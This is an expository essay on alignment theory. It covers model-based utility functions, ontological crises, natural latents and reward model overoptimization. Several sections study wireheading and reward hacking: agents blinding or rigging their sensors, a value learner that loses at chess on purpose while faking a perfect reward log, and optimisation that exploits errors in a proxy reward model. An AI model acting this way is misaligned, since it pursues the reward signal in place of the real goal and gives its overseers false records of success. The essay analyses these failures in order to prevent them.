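
### Scoring a learned model

A world model can represent both the tray and the photograph in front of the camera, so a function that scores the model can distinguish between them. Hibbard took the idea from his own thinking. While writing, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy, based on his mental model of his home. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing that model.

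His method has two steps. The agent first finds the single program q that best explains its history h:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} \; P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q')$$

P(h | q′) is the probability that program q′ would produce that history, and ρ(q′) is its probability before any observations, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then computes utility from z, the history of the chosen program's internal states:

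$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

The agent usually can't be certain of z, so it averages over the possibilities.

Hibbard's main example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, which change at each step as follows:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \;\text{ with probability } \alpha = 0.99, \text{ and the opposite value otherwise}$$

$$r_t = s_{t-1} \qquad\qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

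The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. The agent can observe s and v but not r. It also has a delusion box, a switch it can use to replace both observations with any values it chooses. Its task is to guess r at every step. The designer can't name r in advance, so the utility function gives 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

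The agent spends a training period exploring. When it leaves the switch off, the two observations usually repeat a seven-step pattern. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they could not track the position in such a pattern. If the agent blinds itself for a few steps, the pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interruption, so the position must be stored outside the sensors. Hibbard used a short program to test 1,458 simple sets of rules. Only the true rules reproduced the pattern, apart from a version that merely swapped the two inputs of the "exclusive or". He concluded that the agent would almost certainly learn a model with a third variable, and that the designer's description would then identify r.

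An agent that keeps its sensors working can guess r perfectly, because r is always equal to the value of s one step earlier. If it turns on the switch, it has to calculate s from its last true observation, and it can no longer see the random reversals. A reversal affects some later values of s and leaves others unchanged. Let m be the number of steps at which an unseen reversal would affect the value the agent is now estimating. The estimate is correct if an even number of those reversals took place, which has probability

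$$\frac{1 + 0.98^{m}}{2}$$

Each possible reversal has a probability of 0.01, and 0.98 is 1 − 2 × 0.01. Every seven steps of blindness add 4 to m, so the estimate gradually gets worse:

| Steps since the last true observation of s | m | Probability of estimating s correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

One step later, the agent's guess about r is exactly as good, but after a few hundred steps it is little better than a coin toss. The agent's model predicts this decline, and fake observations bring no benefit because utility depends on r, not on the readings. The agent therefore leaves the switch off.

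If the utility were 1 whenever the reading for s is "true", the same world would have the opposite effect. In the long run s is true half the time, so an agent that left the switch alone would average 0.5, while one that used it would score 1 at every step.

In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe directly and that takes a new random value every four steps. An agent with working sensors is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it blinds itself, the average falls to 0.5. The agent could easily fake the reading of this variable, but that would not help it guess the real value.

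Hibbard also considered whether such an agent might replace its utility function with one that was easier to satisfy. He proved that it would not, assuming that it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any proposed change by its present utility function, and a future self with a different function would do worse by that standard.

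Hibbard demonstrated the method with two examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. In the main example, the agent's actions have no effect on the three hidden variables, so it could tamper only with its own observations. The agent's preference for working sensors also depends on the random reversals. If α were 1, every probability in the table would be 1, and an agent that had learned the rules and the current state would lose nothing by blinding itself.

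### Which part of the model to score

Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's reasoning into a short theorem. They divided the state of the world into an inner state y, which includes things like the position on a chessboard, and a delusion d, which describes what the agent has done to its reward sensor. Suppose the utility function depends only on the inner state. The expected utility of an action a is then

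$$V(a) = \sum_{y,\,d} p(y, d \mid a)\,u(y) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid a)\,u(y)$$

where p is the probability the agent assigns to each result. The delusion disappears from the sum, so tampering with the sensor can't raise the score directly. In their set-up the agent takes only one action, so bad data has no later decisions to spoil. The theorem therefore makes the agent indifferent to tampering, whereas Hibbard's agent has a positive reason to avoid it.

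A function that scores the state of the world can still favour delusion if it does not keep to the inner state. The state of the sensor is also part of the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter's example is a utility equal to the reward after the delusion has acted on it:

$$u(y, d) = d\big(u'(y)\big)$$

Here u′ is the reward an accurate sensor would have reported. An agent with this function gets the highest utility by holding the sensor's reading at its maximum.

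The same thing could happen in the factory. A good model includes both the number on the display and the number of paperclips in the tray. If the designer's description of the goal matched the display rather than the tray, the agent would change the display. An observer would see a high reading and an empty tray, just as with a function of sensor data. But the agent would not be deceived, because its model would correctly record that the tray was empty.

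Value learners can go wrong even if all their candidate functions depend only on the inner state. In another of Everitt and Hutter's chess examples, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. The true utility function gives 0 for the neutral position and −1 for losing. A mistaken alternative also gives 0 for the neutral position but gives +1 for losing. The agent initially assigns probability 2/3 to the true function and 1/3 to the alternative, and it uses the reward it observes to learn which is correct. It can also fix its reward sensor at 1.

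If the agent loses and rigs the sensor, the only function consistent with the reward it sees is the one under which losing is worth 1. The agent can predict that it will become certain of that function, so it expects a utility of 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent loses on purpose. An observer would see it lose repeatedly with a perfect reward log, and its stored beliefs would show complete confidence that losing was the goal.

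Everitt and Hutter prevented this by allowing the agent to take an action only if the rewards it predicts have the probabilities implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. Under those beliefs, losing has a 1/3 chance of earning a reward of 1. With the sensor fixed, that reward is certain, so the restriction forbids the action. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

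Everitt and Hutter also tested the restriction in a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only from the permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor intact. The proof and the simulation cover only a single action followed by a single reward. They left open how to handle longer sequences and how best to make the two sets of probabilities consistent.

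### Matching the description to the model

Hibbard's method gives an agent a reason not to tamper with its sensors, which answers premise 3 of the 2012 argument in his small worlds. It does not answer premise 5, that nobody can write a function that refers to real objects, because he took the matching algorithm for granted. In his example, "the environment variable that is not observed" works because there is only one such variable. Everitt and Hutter considered the main drawback of agents that score states to be that people must specify the utility function by hand. This is especially difficult for a vague aim such as making people happy. If the agent's model is a neural network, the designers may not be able to tell which part of it represents what they care about. A reward maximiser avoids both difficulties, since its designers only have to send it a number.

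If the description matches nothing in the model, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps exploring for something that fits. The factory's machine would examine everything without making anything. This failure is easy to notice and probably easy to fix.

A wrong match would be harder to detect from the agent's records. If the agent's model had one variable for all small pieces of bent wire, the description of a paperclip might match that variable, and the agent would fill the tray with staples. It would keep its sensors working, and its predictions would be accurate. Only someone who knew what a paperclip was and looked in the tray would see the mistake. Collecting more data would not necessarily correct it, just as observing where more shells landed could not correct the position of the cannon's target.

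An inaccurate model causes a different kind of failure. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note by Hibbard, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He is pursuing the right goal, so an observer would see a sensible plan end in an accident. Unlike a wrong match, this error conflicts with evidence the agent could collect, so an agent that survives the accident can correct its model. Correcting the model is also risky, because the new version may no longer contain the variable that the designer's description had matched.

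## Keeping the definition when the agent's model of the world changes

An ontology is the set of objects and properties a model uses to describe the world, and a utility function written over the model assigns numbers to states in that description. If the agent corrects its model and the new description lacks the variable the utility function refers to, the function has no value for the new states, and the agent can't rank its plans until something supplies one. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

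De Blanc's first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but it no longer has anything to put into its utility function.

A utility function defined over sensor data avoids the crisis, because the format of the data stays the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejected that solution because the agent may tamper with the signal. He proposed instead that a programmer write a utility function over one simple ontology and that, before the agent starts running, a general procedure translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt.

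### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested such a procedure on an agent in a corridor that it at first believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The right-end cell has a utility of 1, and every other cell has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

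Each model is a set of probability matrices. For each action x, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over the old states s′. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

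$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find φ without asking anyone what the cells mean, de Blanc required each model to simulate the other. This takes a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. The old model predicts a step in the new one by translating the present state with φ, taking the step in the old corridor, and translating the result back with ψ. The maps are good if, for every action,

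$$T_1^x \approx \psi\,T_0^x\,\phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi$$

and if the same is true with the two models exchanged. De Blanc measured the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program started from random maps and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total. It stopped at several different solutions, so he kept the best of ten runs:

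| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its goal of reaching the right end. The sensor identifies that cell in both models, so the map matches old cell 4 with new cell 5, and the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thought most people would expect this, although he allowed that someone might prefer the agent to stop one step short, where the end used to be.

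The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not try, standing in old cell 2. The new middle cell gets a utility of 0.503 because the search for a map that predicts well divided the probability almost equally between old cells 2 and 3. Treating the middle cell as old cell 2 would wrongly predict that a step to the left leads to the left end, and treating it as old cell 3 would cause the same error on the right.

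An agent with this function would rather have the middle cell for certain than a 50 per cent chance of the second cell and otherwise nothing. Nobody chose that preference. A programmer who meant "one step from the left wall" would give the middle cell 0, while one who meant "away from the wall, but no more than halfway along" would give it 1. In the four-cell corridor, only the second cell meets either goal, so we can't tell from the old function whether the preference is right.

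De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and usually becomes one of its neighbours. He described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

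### The diamond maximiser

Physics offers a harder version of the corridor. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. If N(t) is the number of such atoms at time t, a simple utility function is

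$$U = \int N(t)\,dt$$

The example deliberately leaves out most other difficulties of AI. The agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the rest of the world, and has no rivals like itself. Its goal involves no vague human values. Two obstacles remain. The programmer may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Even with a perfect definition, the programmer may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model.

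AIXI shows how serious the second obstacle is. Its hypotheses are programs that predict percepts, and Yudkowsky had observed that they are otherwise black boxes. One program might contain a model of every atom in some unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out the next bits from AIXI's webcam. To count diamonds in the second program, a function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its thinking, and even then the civilisation would need to have calculated how much diamond there was. Nobody has a general rule that would work on both programs.

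An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the programmer can read. Arbital describes a version of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes of classical atoms, much as physicists might have described them in 1900. Each hypothesis represents an atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function, which a programmer could write in a few lines, counts the type-6 tokens that have exactly four other type-6 tokens on their lists.

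But the real universe is not made of classical atoms. Experiments in quantum physics would give results that no simple atomic hypothesis predicts. AIXI-atomic can consider only atomic hypotheses, so it would adopt the simplest one that fitted the data. According to Arbital, this would probably be a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

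A different agent would behave in the same way. Suppose that it can consider quantum universes, but its function gives all of them the same value c because they contain no type-6 tokens. Let p be the probability that the universe is classical, and D the amount of diamond in it if so. Then

$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p\,E[D \mid a]$$

The first term is the same for every action a, so the agent's choices depend entirely on the second, however small p is. If p were one in a billion, the agent would be almost certain that it lived in a quantum universe. It would still choose to add a single carbon atom to a diamond in the classical universe over making a mountain of ordinary diamond that added nothing there.

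A designer today knows about quantum mechanics and would not make this particular mistake. But physicists have described the world in terms of quantum fields for less than a century, and those fields may turn out to rest on something more fundamental. Arbital concludes that a design should not depend on knowing the final physics, or should at least state clearly that it does.

### Attaching the goal to the new model

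Most people would expect a sensible diamond maker that learned nuclear physics to conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to go on making diamonds. Arbital calls the search for a rule that produces this reaction the utility rebinding problem, and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for very small models, but it could not handle a model as large as one of physics.

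People do something similar without a formula. They go on loving their families after learning that people are made of atoms, though some find the thought distressing. Arbital suggests that this distress may be a human form of the same problem, since people's desires respond to their ordinary mental picture of a person, not to a picture of atoms. De Blanc thought researchers should study how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

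Rebinding also involves decisions about the goal. For example, the most common carbon nucleus has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old function counted carbon without specifying the number of neutrons. If the programmer redefines "carbon" as "a nucleus with six protons", carbon-14 counts, but if the new definition also requires six neutrons, it doesn't. Both definitions give the same result as the old function for every diamond the programmer had in mind.

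Arbital compares this choice with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who has always valued whole human minds may learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has some of those parts but not others. Even knowing all the facts about the chimpanzee's brain would not settle how much the animal matters, but any definition of "person" in terms of brain parts would decide the question, perhaps without anyone noticing. Researchers might be able to write a formula for the clear cases and find a separate way to identify borderline cases and refer them to people.

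The problem can also arise without any new physics. An agent with limited computing power would not model everything atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might represent a one-carat diamond as a single object, although the atomic definition gives a count of about 10²² atoms for it. The utility function has to give the same value at both levels, or a plan's score would depend on how finely the agent modelled it.

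According to Arbital, nobody has yet worked out how to do probability theory with multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. It suggests starting with two levels, with the agent filling in only part of the lower one. Designers would probably need such a theory early, because a program is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

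### Proposed repairs

AIXI-atomic fails because it fixes the physics in advance. A less drastic restriction would fix only the form of the hypotheses. Arbital's example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model made of variables, the causal links between them, and rules for how they change over time. Such networks are general enough that the programmer doesn't have to commit to atoms, but every hypothesis has variables and causes that another program can look up. Ideally, the simplest network that predicts the data would already contain a variable for diamond, and the programmer would only have to find it. This would fail if the best network just simulated some other program, because the agent's model of the world would be inside a black box again.

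The programmer could write a program that searches for the variable by description, as in Hibbard's method. The description might specify six particles of one kind near six of another, in a structure that bonds to four similar structures arranged as a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search every time the model changed. But the programmer would have to guess how the model would represent such a structure.

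Another option is to supply pictures of diamonds and define the goal as whatever causes them. If the goal were the pictures themselves, the agent could obtain them by taking control of its own webcam. But a picture has many causes, including the camera and the photographer, so something has to single out the diamond. Arbital also reports a weakness that it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that can reason about distant superintelligent beings may realise that they could run simulations of agents like itself. If it can't tell whether it is in such a simulation, those beings can make the most probable cause of its pictures anything they like.

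An agent that finds several possible matches could ask its programmers which one they meant. But it must first identify its programmers, and that can fail for the same reason. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them.

A reader who commented on the Arbital article was not convinced by this. The reader argued that an agent that had learned from its percepts what a programmer was could learn it again under a new physical theory. More probably, its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs. The reader thought the difficulty came from the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a fixed model. According to the reader, everyone already agreed that this would not work for realistic goals.

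This is a good argument against treating AIXI-atomic as a typical design. It works less well as a solution, because the proposals the reader preferred define the agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions. An agent can receive the same messages from a real programmer and a convincing imitation, just as it can count the same number of paperclips in a full tray and in a photograph of one. The reader accepted that getting an agent to care about things in the real world was a problem, but thought this was a strange way to describe it.

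Programmers may also be able to avoid the problem without solving it. If an agent's model changes slowly, or the changes leave some levels of it unchanged, people could inspect each update and reattach the goal by hand. Arbital describes ontology identification as one of the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice. This would be easiest with a system that does not redesign itself and whose algorithms people understand.

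Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, wrote that a general solution would need a way to find the goal's objects in any environment the agent might be in, so that its success can be judged. The set of possible environments must include the real one, whatever its physics turns out to be. AIXI may consider a wide enough range of hypotheses, but nobody can read them. AIXI-atomic uses readable hypotheses, none of which describes the real world. Soares added that even an accurate quantum model would contain only rough counterparts of atoms, with many borderline cases. He regarded de Blanc's work as a preliminary study of a problem that was still open.

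Soares's work is also relevant to the part of premise 5 in the 2012 argument about agents inside the world. AIXI can consider every possible environment because it is larger than all of them. Suppose a real agent considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the agent more than t steps per turn, so simulating a world that contains the agent also takes more than t steps, and none of the agent's hypotheses can describe that world. This rules out one way of building an agent inside the world, but it doesn't show that every other way must fail.

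### Goals in a mistaken model

The designer of a diamond maximiser at least knows what diamond is, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that many human goals refer to things that exist only in people's models of the world. He treats these things as latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are examples, because people infer them from light and sound.

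Wentworth represents a person as an expected utility maximiser with a causal model of the world. The person's utility is a function of the true values of the latent variables in that model, since someone who wants a stranger to be happy wants more than to believe that the stranger is happy. The person may never find out whether the stranger is happy, or even think about the stranger.

A person's model of the world may be wrong. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts, and an AI with a better model tries to help. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the person's utility function has no input, because nothing in the better model is a ghost. Wentworth calls the task of finding what a latent variable corresponds to in the world, if anything, the pointers problem. It is the same as de Blanc's problem, except that the old ontology is in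 a person's head, where no programmer can read it.

Learning from the person's judgements does not avoid this. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

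The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but the person would then have to predict what the actions would do. Some actions might not fit the person's model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model. The AI can't fill these gaps by watching behaviour, because people may care about the happiness of others they can never affect, and nothing they do will reveal how much.

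Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as trees, are unlike the ghost. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern because it is useful for prediction. If mathematicians could say exactly when this must happen, a programmer would know which concepts were likely to survive a change of model.

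### When two models must share a concept

Levine's September 2026 survey, *Math for AI safety*, reaches a similar question from a theorem by Richens and Everitt. Suppose observers know an agent's utility function and can watch its decisions under many different changes to its environment. If those decisions are always close to the best available, the observers can use them to recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The theorem covers decisions that don't themselves change the environment, and it doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally. The recovered model also has to use some set of latent variables, and Levine asks whose they would be.

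Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one model's latent variables must translate into another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements of two parts of the world. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's with $\Lambda^B$. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. Both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
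2. In each model, the latent variable explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once its value is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses within these assumptions. The theorem states that she has this guarantee if, and only if, her variable also satisfies a condition called redundancy:

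$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

This means either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the value of $\Lambda^A$. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, a guarantee that covers every latent variable Bob could choose must cover X₁ and X₂ themselves, since either satisfies mediation. Each observable must therefore determine $\Lambda^A$ by itself.

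The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a standard example. A precise measurement of any moderately large region reveals the temperature of the whole. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region tells us almost nothing more about the molecules in a distant region. Any other model that makes the same predictions and explains what the regions have in common must contain the temperature in some form, even an unnamed one.

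Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their theorem that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this. The second set of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

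For the diamond maximiser, such a theorem could provide a guarantee that de Blanc's procedure can't. If "diamond" were a natural latent in the old model, every new model that met the theorem's assumptions would contain enough information to recover it, so the programmer would not have to foresee the new physics. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that a scientific concept that is a natural latent in an old theory should carry over to later ones.

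The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists. Suppose two gauges each show 0 or 1 equally often and agree nine times out of ten. Alice treats the first gauge's reading as the true state, and Bob treats the second's as the true state. They make the same predictions and both satisfy mediation, but knowing Bob's variable leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. No exact natural latent exists in this case, because it would have to be known with certainty from either gauge alone. Since all four combinations of readings can occur, only a constant meets that condition, and a constant would not explain why the gauges usually agree.

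The first assumption is also a serious limitation when an agent changes its own model, because it usually does so to predict better. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after moving right three times, but the new model predicts that it won't. The theorem can still apply to observations on which the models agree, such as what happens when the agent pushes against a wall. A diamond maximiser would need a definition of diamond based only on evidence that the old physics already predicted correctly.

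The theorem also does not settle borderline cases. If X₁ and X₂ record chemical reactions, carbon-12 and carbon-14 give almost the same results, and the latent variable need not separate them. It may have to if X₁ and X₂ record precise weights. The programmer would therefore decide what counts as carbon by choosing the measurements.

### Sorting information into concepts

A natural latent is a single variable that two or more observations share, but a realistic model has many concepts, which apply to different and overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with this case. A LessWrong review, *Condensation*, compares the theory's aims and methods with those of the work on natural latents.

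A small example shows how condensation differs from ordinary data compression. Suppose one observation consists of the results of two fair coin tosses, a and b, and a second consists of a and a third toss, c. A compressed file could store all three results in three bits, but anyone who wanted only the first observation would have to read the whole file to get two bits. Condensation stores a in a place that both observations share, and b and c in separate places. Reading either observation then takes two bits and reading both takes three, which is the minimum in every case. *Condensation and relevance*, a later post about the theory, calls this property local relevance, because small parts of the stored information are enough to answer typical questions.

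In this example, any arrangement that reaches all three minimums must store something equivalent to *a* in the shared place. Eisenstat proves a general result of this kind. As the blog post *Elementary condensation* summarises it, the data has a right set of concepts, and any two agents that divide it up well enough will agree on them. Exact agreement requires every observation to which a shared concept applies to be enough, by itself, to reveal the concept's value, which is a demanding condition much like redundancy. If the data only roughly meets this condition, information leaks between neighbouring concepts, and two agents may draw the boundaries differently.

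*Math for AI safety* describes natural latents as "a first answer" to the question of whether models that make identical predictions must be translatable into each other, and condensation as another approach to it. For simplicity, the survey's account of agents leaves out those that revise their world models, which are the ones that need a translation. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses revision directly by asking why concepts split, merge and change their names as explanations improve. It looks for an answer in algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics behind AIXI's preference for short programs.

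None of this mathematics identifies which variable a programmer means by "diamond". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, even when natural latents exist, two agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and infer that a baby must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing the word.

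## Learning the definition from examples or taking it from language

In 2022, as part of research at the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argued that designers of capable AI will have to teach it goals by example. He thought none of them would manage to write a goal such as "make paperclips" by hand.

### Why Millidge expected learned utility functions

Millidge was writing about agents like AIXI, in which a planner uses a fixed utility function and a designer could replace either part without changing the other. Such an agent needs what he called a utility oracle, a function that exists from the start and gives a consistent value to any state of the world. He tried to write one for paperclips. Its output is just a number of paperclips, and its input has to be either the agent's sensor data or its estimate of the state of the world.

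Defining a utility function over sensor data causes three problems besides wireheading. The designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the agent's cameras. Paperclips count only while the agent can see them, so it does best by staring at the ones it has and loses utility if it looks away to make more. The agent may also install a better camera or switch one off for repair, and the function then receives data it wasn't designed to handle.

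An agent that scores its own estimate of the world can still count a paperclip it is no longer looking at. Its utility function may still lose its meaning when the agent's ontology changes, as in de Blanc's corridor. Millidge saw a bigger difficulty, which remains even if the ontology eventually stabilises. The designer has to write the function at the beginning, so they need to know how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips. The designer could write the function in human concepts and let the machine learn how those correspond to its own, but the machine would then still have to learn part of its utility function.

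Millidge admitted that he could not prove the task impossible, but he expected designers to give up on it and use a learned function $u_\theta(x)$ instead. Here x is a state of the world, and θ is a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the function reproduces the scores given to a set of example states. An agent that plans ahead especially needs such a function, because it can receive rewards from the world for what it has done, but not for the futures it imagines.

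Anyone who takes this approach accepts much of premise 5 of the 2012 argument, that nobody can write the function. But an agent with a learned measure could still pursue real paperclips, just as the ruthless coffee drinker pursues real coffee.

Millidge thought this made AI safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. People could correct a learned function after deployment by supplying more examples. Neural networks are good at concepts with fuzzy edges, and he saw no reason why they should generalise worse about goals than about anything else. But the function might learn the wrong thing from the examples, it might drift as the agent went on learning, and the planner would tend to find the function's mistakes.

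Millidge also hoped that a planner exploiting those mistakes would fail because its plans would fit the noise in the function and look incoherent. The function's accuracy would then limit how powerful the agent could become. A reader on LessWrong objected that maximising any function is coherent behaviour. If a learned function broke so that it depended only on a sensor reading, an agent like AIXI could pursue that reading consistently and effectively. The objection is logically sound. A plan can seem absurd to the designers and still work, so whether Millidge's hope holds depends on what kinds of errors real learned functions make.

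### Searching for a high score

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good an outcome or an answer is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the kind that developers use to train language models. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After thousands of these comparisons, engineers train a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the standard method, training adjusts this network until the following formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

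$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the one people prefer. If answer a scores 1 higher, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 higher, to 95 per cent. No one has to specify what makes an answer good.

Engineers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Both methods favour high-scoring answers, but an answer can score high either because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

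A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agent compares N plans. Their true values X follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score S is the true value plus an independent error Z with the same distribution. The agent takes the plan with the highest score. For errors of this kind, the expected true value of a plan that scores s is

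$$E[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, s$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is error, however many plans the agent compares. Comparing more plans increases both the error and the true value, so more searching always helps a little.

The example now includes a rare kind of mistake. The reward model gives one plan in every thousand a score of 10, although that plan's true value is −5. The table gives average results for the plan the agent picks.

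| Plans compared | Score, ordinary errors only | True value, ordinary errors only | Score with rare mistakes | True value with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −5.00 |

With the rare mistakes included, the true value peaks at about 1.27 when the agent compares around 40 plans, then collapses while the score keeps rising. Testing the reward model on a hundred random plans would probably miss all the plans it mistakenly scores highly, but an agent that searches ten thousand will almost certainly find one and choose it.

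### What experiments have measured

Gao and colleagues looked for this effect in language models in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

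The gold score rose and later fell. To measure how hard they had optimised, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, between the language model's answers before and after. For best-of-n sampling, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d for the square root of K, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α measures the early benefit of optimising and β the damage that comes later, so the score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same general shape. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the score fell.

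As in the calculation above, independent noise alone could not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. They also warned against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems, because none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

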